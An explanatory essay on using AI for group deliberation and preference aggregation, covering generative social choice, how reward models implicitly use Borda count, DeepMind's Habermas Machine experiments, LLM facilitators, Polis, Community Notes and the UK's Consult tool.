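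The share rose after deliberation, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned more. People did not generally agree more about what to do, so growing consensus can't explain the result. The researchers suggest that people came to agree on what the choice was about. For example, people who discuss energy may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They can then see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, even if they disagree about which matters more. Some participants may have copied the rankings of politicians they trust, but the larger effect among people who learned more suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation.

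This is encouraging for deliberation about AI, where many questions are still unfamiliar to the public. But critics argue that agreeing on a single dimension is very demanding and leaves little room for pluralism. A participant who objects to wind farms because they spoil a sacred landscape has no natural place on a line from cheap to clean energy. The people who write the briefing material may also influence which dimension everyone adopts.

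### Letting the options change

The classical theorems assume a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) cites Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, where voters could not choose a compromise between staying and a clean break, however popular it might have been. An LLM can write options that nobody has proposed and predict from people's own words how they would rate each one.

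LLMs come with no guarantees, however, so Fish and colleagues split the work in two. They first prove what a procedure would achieve with a perfect model, then test how close a real model comes. They apply this approach to summarising many opinions in a short list, or slate, of statements. A slate can include opposing views, so it avoids the hardest part of Arrow's problem, which is producing one ranking for everybody. It also achieves less than a single ranking would, because it can represent a disagreement fairly without settling it.

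Their procedure asks the model two kinds of question:

- A *discriminative query* asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
- A *generative query* takes a group of people and a number *r*, and asks for the statement whose *r*-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

In a group of 100 people, setting *r* to 100 produces the statement that makes the least satisfied reader as satisfied as possible, but that statement may be bland. Setting *r* to 1 may produce a statement that delights only one person.

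### What a group of twenty is owed

Suppose 100 people discuss AI companions and the organiser wants five statements. For the five to represent everyone equally, each should stand for 20 people. Sixty participants want companions to leave users alone, 20 want gentle suggestions and 20 want a time limit. An LLM has written five versions of the "leave alone" view, and all 60 supporters like every version.

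Choosing the five most popular statements would fill the slate with these five versions, since each has 60 supporters and no other statement has more than 20. The other 40 people would agree with nothing on the slate. If 20 people share a view that one statement could express, they have a fair claim to one of the five places, because they make up a fifth of the group.

Fish and colleagues turn this claim into a condition they call balanced justified representation. Let *n* be the number of people and *k* the number of statements. It must be possible to match every person to one statement on the slate, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group *S* can point to a statement α and a rating level θ for which all of the following hold:

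1. |S| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement.
2. Everyone in the group would rate α at θ or higher.
3. Everyone in the group rates their own matched statement below θ.

The slate with five versions of one view fails this test because all 20 people who want a time limit dislike the statement they have and would rate one expressing their own view highly.

Matching each statement to an equal number of people also matters. Suppose a slate has one "leave alone" statement, two for suggestions and two for limits. Everyone likes at least one statement, so the slate satisfies an older condition called justified representation. But the 60 per cent of people who favour "leave alone" get only 20 per cent of the slate. Under the balanced version, only 20 of them can be matched to that statement, so the other 40 have a valid complaint.

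The guarantee only rules out leaving every member of the group below the level θ, so one member at or above θ is enough to meet it. A stronger guarantee would forbid any case in which 20 people all prefer some other statement to their own. Fish and colleagues prove that this can be impossible, using an example of two groups whose preferences form cycles like Condorcet's.

### How the procedure works

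To choose five statements for 100 people, the procedure first finds the statement whose twentieth-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, matches it to the 20 people who like it most, and sets them aside. It then repeats this with the remaining people until the slate has five statements. In the companion example, the resulting slate has three "leave alone" statements, one for suggestions, and one for limits.

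To prove this, suppose 20 people had a valid complaint, because they would all rate some statement α at θ or higher but were all matched to statements they rate below θ. At the start of the round in which the procedure set aside the first of them, all 20 were still present, so α was available and its twentieth-highest rating was at least θ. The procedure chose a statement that scored at least as well and matched it to the 20 people who rated it highest. The first person set aside was in that group, so she rated her statement at θ or higher, which contradicts the complaint.

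The argument covers every statement anyone could write, not just those on a list, but it requires a model that can consider everyone's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model can read the opinions of only an eighth of the group at a time, and those opinions can take any pattern, the number of queries needed to guarantee the result grows exponentially with the size of the group.

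The problem becomes manageable if people's views differ along a limited number of dimensions, because the model can then work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on the size of the population. For five statements, three dimensions and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula for the sample size gives roughly 12,000 people, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The result could therefore be useful for a national consultation but not for a town meeting.

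### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, the researchers tried the procedure on abortion policy with 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and 2020 vote. Participants explained their views in writing and rated five example statements on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). The software used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both kinds of query.

The model was fairly good at predicting ratings. When it had not been given a person's rating of a statement, its prediction was off by 0.93 points on average. It correctly ordered 86.7 per cent of pairs of cases whose real ratings differed. It was worse at generative queries because it was poor at identifying people who could agree with one another. The researchers instead used a clustering program to group similar opinions, then had the model write a statement for each group.

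Three of the five final statements were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for it being legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to maximise the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

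However, GPT-4o did nearly as well when the researchers gave it all the responses and asked for five statements. With that slate, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings and three felt less than well represented. Much of the success therefore came from the model or from views on abortion falling into familiar camps. The procedure did better on proportionality. The largest group with a shared complaint against its slate had five members, compared with nine for the plain GPT-4o slate. A violation would require a group of 20. But the researchers could only check for complaints based on statements from the other slate, so this doesn't prove that either slate met the condition.

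As a safeguard for important decisions, they also suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as the AI's slate, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if no participant's statement reveals a violation. People would then have the final say even if the model made serious mistakes.

### When the model makes mistakes

The original proof assumes perfect answers, which no LLM gives. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) shows how much of the guarantee still holds when the answers are wrong. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that larger groups control more of the text.

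They allow for four kinds of error. Predicted ratings may be off by up to β points. A new statement may fall short of the requested rating by up to δ points, and may win only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would have won. The model may also search only among statements shorter than the limit, which they represent by a fraction μ. They prove that a revised procedure still rules out any complaint in which both of these hold:

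- The group is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size.
- Its members' matched statements are all more than 2β + δ points below the level they could have had.

For example, suppose β and δ are both one point, γ is 0.8 and there is no error in length. In the 100-person case, a group would need 25 members instead of 20 for the guarantee to apply. Even then, people who would rate another statement "exceptionally" might get one that they rate only "well", three points lower. This guarantee is loose, and the real one would probably be looser, because β has to cover the largest prediction error and the average error in the abortion pilot was already close to one point.

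Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can make this worst-case loss from rating errors any smaller. In simulations, where they could control the errors, the procedure did much better on average than in the worst case.

Their working version, PROSE, needs only a text from each person. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. It had the highest average score on all four datasets, and they found violations of the proportionality condition less often than with any of the four alternatives. But the scores came from a second set of GPT-4o prompts, since nobody could ask the original writers. On reviews of an obesity drug, PROSE scored 3.39 out of 6, while GPT-4o scored 3.15 without seeing any reviews, and the difference was just short of statistically significant. A good score may partly reflect a model's ability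 to guess what people usually say about a familiar topic.

### The vote hidden in chatbot training

Many chatbots already depend on a rule for combining preferences, although the people who supply them may not know it. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to give each answer a single score. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If the raters disagree, the score has to combine their views somehow.

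Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the usual method implicitly ranks answers by Borda count. The panel of five illustrates how this happens, with A, B and C now standing for three chatbot answers. Three people rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and the developer collects every comparison equally often.

| Answer | Share of wins against the other two | Average |
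|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model will give B the highest score because B wins the most comparisons overall, even though most of the panel prefers A to B and A to C. A would have won if C had not been in the set. A developer can therefore change which of two answers the chatbot is trained to give by adding a third, without any rater changing their mind about the first two.

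In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied reward models that score answers by adding up weighted features, such as length or politeness. They proved that the standard method and a broad family of similar ones can violate even Arrow's unanimity condition by giving a lower score to the answer everyone prefers. These methods can also go against clear majorities. The researchers designed an alternative that avoids both failures, so neither is inevitable when developers learn from people who disagree.

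*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should choose deliberately whose feedback to collect, what to ask and how to combine the responses. Social choice theorists have studied such decisions for decades. Arrow's theorem would still apply if developers used this work openly. But if a company published its rule for combining feedback and the comparisons it had used, outsiders could check whether answer B won because people preferred it or because answer C was in the set.

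## Can an AI mediator help a group find common ground?

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine predicts a separate ranking for each member of a group and counts the rankings as votes, unlike the usual reward models behind chatbots. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people will come to agree if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

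### How the Habermas Machine works

The design copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately before proposing terms. Participants never talk to one another. A typical group of five takes about 15 minutes to go through these steps on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
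2. A generative model drafts 16 candidate group statements. It is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla LLM that the researchers trained further on statements earlier participants had rated highly.
3. A smaller model, the personalised reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method and keeps the winner.
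5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners, usually four. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winning statement to write revised versions. The participants rank these, then choose between the best revised statement and the best initial one.

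The reward model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. It gives a statement *s* a score r(s, o), where *o* is the person's written opinion, and training adjusts the scores to fit this formula for the chance that the person prefers *s* to another statement *t*:

P(s preferred to t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(s, o) − r(t, o)))

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. The system uses the scores only to rank one person's drafts and never adds up scores from different people.

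### Three people and three drafts

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara use the system to discuss AI companions. As before, Ann objects to interference, Ben wants suggestions to see friends, and Cara wants a daily time limit. The generative model drafts three statements:

- X: Adults should decide for themselves how much they use a companion.
- Y: Companions should let users choose in advance whether they want reminders to see friends.
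- Z: Companions should limit daily use, because heavy use can make loneliness worse.

The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Cara | Z | Y | X |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices gives a tie. But in head-to-head votes, Ben and Cara prefer Y to X, and Ann and Ben prefer Y to Z. The Schulze method always picks a statement that beats every other one head-to-head, so Y wins, although none of the three had asked for a choice in advance.

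If the head-to-head results form a cycle, the Schulze method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest victory. With three statements, this amounts to ignoring the narrowest of the three victories. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful because an LLM may draft the same compromise several times.

Now suppose the reward model has predicted Cara's ranking incorrectly. She actually thinks reminders are useless and prefers X to Y. With her real ranking, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The margins are equal, so the three statements tie. An error about one person's second choice has turned a tie into a clear win for Y. The participants' own vote gives some protection against such errors, but they can choose only among the drafts that the simulated election selects.

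### Tests against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and were promised a generous bonus for every statement their group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

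The human mediators were amateurs, so we can infer little from the result about how the system would compare with a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. Participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less influenced by the writer's own opinion than those written by human mediators. But their ratings showed no detectable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view. So the evidence that the machine is fairer than a human mediator is weaker than the evidence that it writes better.

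Revising the statements in response to critiques made them more popular. In three further sets of groups, totalling 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. To check whether people simply valued a text more because they had worked on it, the researchers asked 245 new participants to write critiques, then showed them some statements that used the critiques and some that ignored them. The groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

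The team also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election (the predicted rankings and the vote count) contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. The small reward model also outperformed a much larger off-the-shelf LLM, and they attribute this to the smaller model's training on people's real preferences for this task.

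An automated test gives some reason to repeat the ablations. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applied a Habermas-style method to a small open model and varied the number of candidate statements. A score based on how predictable the text is to language models was almost the same with one candidate as with fifty, and a simpler way of picking the best statement did better throughout. But no people read the statements, so this is much weaker evidence than the votes of real groups.

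### Did the groups become less divided?

Before and after the discussions, participants rated how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. An 80–20 split scores 60 points, and an even split scores zero.

In the three main sets of groups, the score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. But participants reported no change in their own views in 60 per cent of rounds, and a move towards the group's opinion in 30 per cent.

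The mediator's text seems to do more than show people what the others think. When the researchers had 372 participants read and rate one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, agreement did not change. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so a good text may have this effect whoever writes it. The machine's main advantage would then be writing one in seconds instead of minutes.

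The people in this control condition also didn't talk to one another. The experiment suggests that AI mediation reduces division more than silent reading does, but it doesn't compare AI mediation with ordinary conversation.

### What happened to minority views

People moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The group's initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent, so the machine may simply have written up what most people thought.

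Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight each group statement gave to the minority, using a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They drew a line between a statement agreeing with the position under discussion and one disagreeing with it, then measured where each opinion and group statement fell along the line. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave them a proportionate weight of 0.29. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36, probably because the initial statement appealed mainly to the majority and the minority then objected.

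These figures are averages, and the Schulze method doesn't guarantee them in any particular group. If three of five members rank the same statement first, it wins regardless of what the other two think. The statement reflects the other two members' views only if a draft includes them and the majority is willing to accept that draft. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) calls for guarantees of minority influence that hold in every possible deliberation, and questions whether the system samples enough drafts to find common ground reliably.

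The measurement is also rough, since a text's place on the line accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in participants' stated positions. It shows which side a statement leans towards but not whether the statement includes the minority's reasons, which the minority may care about more.

### A representative British sample

Most participants were volunteers from an online recruitment platform. To test the system on a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, and all the groups discussed the same nine questions.

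Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. In exploratory analyses, groups also tended to move in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Evidence of growing support for national pride, a higher minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions was weaker. Views on Brexit did not change.

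On asylum, a minority position became a majority one, even though the participants had heard no experts and received no evidence from the organisers. Tessler and colleagues found no statistically detectable link between the side that a group's statements favoured and the direction in which its members moved. This is reassuring for readers who suspect that the AI nudged participants through crude political bias, but the test could miss subtler influences, such as a tendency to put one side's reasons more persuasively.

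### AI facilitators in a live conversation

Other researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested AI in conversations between people. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which 879 people helped divide $7,200 of real money among charities. Groups of three completed three rounds. In each round, every participant privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it for five minutes in a text chat, and then divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations.

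The first study, with 204 people, gave three LLMs the same simple instructions to help the group agree. The second, with 675 people, compared two styles of facilitation with groups that had no facilitator. One facilitator summarised the discussion, while the other looked for problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and asked questions.

The main measure was a consensus score from 0 to 100. Facilitation's effects on it were consistently positive but not statistically significant. Scores had little room to improve, since the median was already 91 after the first round's discussion.

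Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, many of them because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts don't show more equal participation. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in how many messages each member sent, which was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the questioner. People sent slightly fewer messages when either facilitator was present. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too harsh, because a quiet person may have been heard better if the facilitator repeated their one suggestion to everyone. Message counts can't show whether this happened, and the researchers want future studies to measure influence as well.

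The facilitators also affected where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioner, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser, than without a facilitator. These are substantial changes, since an equal split among three charities would give each about 33 per cent. The transcripts suggest that this happened because the facilitators kept restating divisions that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which made them seem more legitimate or gave people a number to start from. The analysis was exploratory, so the size of the effect needs confirming. But it shows how an assistant could influence a decision without favouring any cause, and participants reported more trust in the process with either facilitator than without one.

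### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments look contradictory if the question is whether AI helps groups agree. They tested different kinds of help, against different alternatives:

| | Habermas Machine | Charity studies |
|---|---|---|
| What the group produced | A shared statement | Three private divisions of a budget |
| Contact between people | None | Live text chat |
| How the researchers prepared the AI | Training on people's ratings and rankings | Written instructions to off-the-shelf models |
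| Comparison for agreement | Reading one another's opinions | Chatting without AI |
| Room for more agreement | Initial disagreement in 77 per cent of rounds | Median consensus of 91 after the first discussion |

A written statement can include several views, for example by recording that the group agrees on a goal but not on how to reach it. A budget can't do this as easily because a dollar given to one charity can't go to another. The charity groups also had a direct incentive to agree, and five minutes of conversation was usually enough for them to reach agreement.

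So a mediator's text may bring people together more than silent reading does, while a facilitator adds little to a conversation that is already going well. A direct test would compare the Habermas Machine with unassisted conversation and with a professional mediator, using groups that discuss the same divisive question.

Independent confirmation would also help, because nobody outside DeepMind seems to have published a replication of the Habermas Machine experiments with human participants. The closest evidence Tessler and colleagues cite in 2026 comes from Stanford's Deliberative Polling platform, where participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. The automated moderator ran the discussions but didn't write group statements.

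### Agreement without understanding

Some critics object that the Habermas Machine doesn't produce deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people in isolated pods making policy by exchanging text with a machine. He argues that deliberation depends on trust, empathy and respect, which grow partly through the friction of dealing with one another. The experiments did not measure how participants' attitudes towards one another changed. Sætra also worries that people who see the AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically, and the charity results strengthen this concern.

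Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes the related criticism that the system's design puts too much value on agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people's role to supplying opinions and rating text. Habermas's ideas may also not support such a system. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises an argument by another critic, Volpe, that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

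DeepMind's researchers reply that people can find common ground without sharing a belief, by accepting a statement as a fair record of where they agree and differ. They can then use it as the basis for a vote or a negotiation. The researchers add that trust matters more in some deliberations than in others, since a committee revising a document may only need wording it can accept. In surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one.

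This is a good defence of the system as a drafting tool, but it leaves Sætra's point about relationships unanswered, because someone can learn what her opponents think without coming to respect them more.

AI could instead prepare people to talk to one another. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first discussed their views with a chatbot that prompted them to reflect without steering them towards an answer. Their later group discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of deliberative quality than those of people who had not reflected beforehand, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected without help. Chatbot users also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them and a deeper understanding of their reasoning. These gains are modest, but they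 suggest that AI can support conversation between people without replacing it.

### From five people to a thousand

The Habermas Machine's inventors warn that its statements may become bland in large groups. This is plausible, because a sentence that 1,000 people can all endorse has to avoid anything that even a few of them reject. But in groups of five, outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than those written by humans.

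Instead of one statement, a large group could also adopt a slate of several, as Fish and colleagues propose, or a text that sets out its main disagreements. Either would reduce the pressure to be vague.

Minority views may be harder to preserve. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs on summarising a collection of 3,000 opinions and found that they tended to under-represent minority positions. The Habermas Machine's simulated election might correct this, since every member has a vote, but nobody has shown that it does in large groups.

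Splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, as DeepMind's researchers suggest, might not help either. Suppose a tenth of the people hold a minority view and organisers seat one of them at each table. If every table's statement leaves out the lone dissenter's view, that view disappears at the first stage. Seating some of the dissenters together would give them a better chance of being heard, but somebody would have to decide which minorities deserve this treatment.

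### Checking what an AI wrote

Anyone can check whether a group statement is fair to five short opinions by reading them all. Checking it against 1,000 opinions of 65 words each would mean reading 65,000 words, about as much as a novel, and remembering enough of them to notice what the statement left out.

Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. Software would first look for contributions similar in meaning to the clause, then regenerate the clause without them to see whether they had made a difference. Participants could ask where a clause came from or what their own contribution had influenced, and the system would report a confidence level for each link. Each person could challenge three clauses per round, with extra challenges for members of under-represented groups, and people would have the final say on the text.

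This would divide the work of checking, because each participant could look for her own opinion instead of mastering all 1,000. It would also help to reveal invented opinions, since a clause without a source would stand out. Omissions are harder to find this way, so Zaghouani adds a score that penalises a statement for leaving out important criticisms. The proposal is still only a design, and its similarity scores could be wrong.

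The 2026 assessment by Tessler and colleagues also suggests letting participants see and correct the reward model's prediction of how they would rank the drafts. In the companion example, Cara could point out that she prefers X to Y. This would especially help people whose views the model is more likely to misread, such as those who don't write in standard English. A second AI could also look for flaws in a statement. In earlier research, people noticed more mistakes in summaries with this kind of help, though the second AI might miss the same flaws as the first.

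### What remains untested

The experiments assumed that people wrote what they really thought, and their answers had no consequences. If a statement could change the law, Cara might pretend to prefer no rule to reminders. That would turn a certain win for Y into a three-way tie, which her favourite might then win. The system's complexity makes such tactics hard to plan, but Tessler and colleagues expect that some people could learn them by using the system repeatedly. They call for tests in which people try to manipulate the result.

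They also don't know whether people would take part in good faith, or trust the AI mediator, once a decision had real political consequences. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, although they had not seen what such a system could produce.

The Habermas Machine does not check facts. If all five members of a group greatly overestimate how many asylum seekers the country admits, the group statement may repeat the error, and the members are unlikely to correct it in their critiques. Citizens' assemblies try to prevent this by hearing from experts before they deliberate. DeepMind's researchers suggest that an AI could help by using a balanced set of vetted sources to answer participants' questions. Somebody would have to choose those sources, and the AI would have more opportunities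 to influence the participants.

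## How are the views of thousands or millions of people collected?

The Habermas Machine's experiments used groups of about five people, but Polis, an open-source web application from 2012, can handle thousands. Its participants don't talk to one another either. They vote on short statements, and the software analyses only the votes, not the wording of the statements, so it works in any language.

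### How Polis works

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain the method. Suppose an organiser asks how AI companions should treat lonely users and posts a few statements to start the conversation. The process then has five steps:

1. Each participant sees one statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can add a new statement for others to vote on.
2. The software puts the votes in a matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven.
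3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, reduces the matrix to a two-dimensional map. The first dimension is the combination of statements on which participants differ most, and the second captures as much as it can of the remaining differences.
4. A method called K-means clustering groups people with their neighbours on the map. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.
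5. The software picks out the statements that distinguish each group from everyone else, and ranks statements by their support across all the groups.

Polis has no reply button, so a participant who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a better one, but can't answer its author. Small and colleagues left out discussion threads to make it harder for individuals to drag the conversation off topic. The drawback is that people can vote without hearing or giving any reasons. In that respect, Polis is closer to a survey that participants write themselves than to deliberation.

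Few people will vote on hundreds of statements, so the software has to choose which ones to show. A statement's chance of coming up next is proportional to its priority:

priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated shares of voters who agree and who pass, E measures how much the statement helps to place people on the map, and N is the number of votes the statement has received so far. The last factor favors new statements. It starts at nine, falls to two after 15 votes, and then approaches one. But a statement that early voters reject will reach fewer people, even if those who arrive later would have liked it. Moderators can also remove statements, which gives them some power over the result.

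The map also leaves out much of the variation in votes. In a 2015 conversation about Uber for Taiwan's vTaiwan project, its two dimensions captured only 28 per cent of it. The software always divides participants into at least two groups, even if they mostly agree.

### A score that rewards agreement between groups

Bridging means ranking statements by support across groups that usually disagree, not by total support. Polis does this with a consensus score:

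score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting for too much. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement, and she agreed, the formula puts the group's agreement at two-thirds instead of 100 per cent. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

Suppose 100 people discuss AI companions, and the software finds a group of 80 who dislike interference and a group of 20 who worry about loneliness. Statement A is "Adults should be free to use companions as much as they like", and statement B is "Companions should let users set their own reminders to see friends". Everyone votes on both.

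| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 4 | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 = 0.20 |
| B | 52 | 13 | 65% | 53/82 × 14/22 = 0.41 |

A has the most total support, but B has the highest bridging score. That score multiplies the groups' levels of support, so weak support in one group lowers a statement's score even if it is popular elsewhere, and the group of 20 counts as much as the group of 80.

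The ranking therefore depends on how the software groups people. Suppose it had split the same people into two halves, each with 40 from the larger group and ten from the smaller. If 38 people in each half agreed with A, it would score 0.56. B, with 33 in one half and 32 in the other, would still score 0.41. A would now rank first on both measures, even though nobody had changed their vote. The clustering wouldn't split people this way if loneliness were their main disagreement, but it might if they were more divided over something else, such as privacy.

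B deserves first place if the organiser wants a rule that both groups can accept. But if A were a demand for equal rights and the smaller group would lose a privilege, bridging would favour the status quo. The score also ignores how much people care, so a bland statement that everybody mildly supports can rank first. Small and colleagues hope to let participants mark statements as important. For now, the score works better for finding proposals worth discussing than for making decisions. Because small groups get so much weight, an organised campaign also has a reason to create one out of fake participants.

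### Bridging without groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, applies bridging without sorting people into groups. Contributors write notes to add to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. The system predicts each rating with this equation, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) sets out:

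r̂(u, n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here r̂ is the predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n*, μ is a general average, and i_u measures how generously the user rates. f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of that scale. i_n measures the note's appeal to people of any viewpoint, and a note appears only if i_n is high.

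In a simplified example without μ and i_u, one camp of users is at −1 on the scale and the other is at +1. Everyone in the first camp rates a note 1, for helpful, and everyone in the second rates it 0. The equation fits these ratings if f_n is −0.5 and i_n is 0.5. If 90 of the 100 raters belong to the first camp, the note's average rating is 0.9, but i_n is still 0.5. A note that 80 per cent of each camp finds helpful has an i_n of 0.8, so it does better despite its lower average.

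The software learns the scale from the ratings alone. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out that the software uses no political data and that the scale needn't run from left to right. *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper that uses the system's earlier name, contrasts this continuous scale with Polis's clusters, which require extra assumptions. It also reports survey evidence that bridging is better than a method without it at picking notes that people of different political affiliations find helpful.

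X uses only one scale of viewpoints, to avoid fitting the model to noise, so it could miss disagreements that this scale doesn't capture. For example, Americans of both parties might approve a note that most readers in other countries would find misleading. Meta has modelled its own notes on X's, and YouTube has also tested a bridging system. According to *Community Notes* (2025), X has published its algorithm and data, so outsiders can check how it chooses notes. YouTube has not published its rating algorithm.

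### What language models add

LLMs can add people's reasons to these votes by finding topics in their comments, summarising and translating the comments, and asking follow-up questions. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) was an early study of combining LLMs with this kind of voting.

Some government consultations attract hundreds of thousands of written responses, so governments have a practical reason to want AI's help with them. The UK government's Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult, which finds themes in the answers to each question and then matches each response to those themes. The Scottish Government tried it on a consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Its *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* records responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations.

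*Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) found that Consult ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did. Its F1 score for matching responses to themes was 0.76 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the software's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, so 76 per cent on both would give a score of 0.76.

This is a good result for a first pass, but it may overstate the software's accuracy. The reviewers were checking labels that Consult had already assigned, and the median review took 23 seconds, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. A reviewer working at that speed may accept a label that is plausible but wrong. Similar rankings also don't show whether Consult caught rare views, because missing an argument that only five people made would not change the list of leading themes. DSIT's *Consult*,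 the official record from the UK's technology department, describes the tool as a first stage that analysts must follow with deeper work.

### How faithful are the summaries?

LLMs are good at telling whether a comment supports or opposes a proposal, but much less consistent in identifying its main argument. For *When Models Disagree* (2026), Najera, Moon and colleagues gave four LLMs 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about the range of food that shops must stock if they accept food stamps. The models' average accuracy in identifying support or opposition was between 93 and 96 per cent, measured against 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves. But when the models named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4 per cent of comments, and they gave three or four different answers on 78 per cent.

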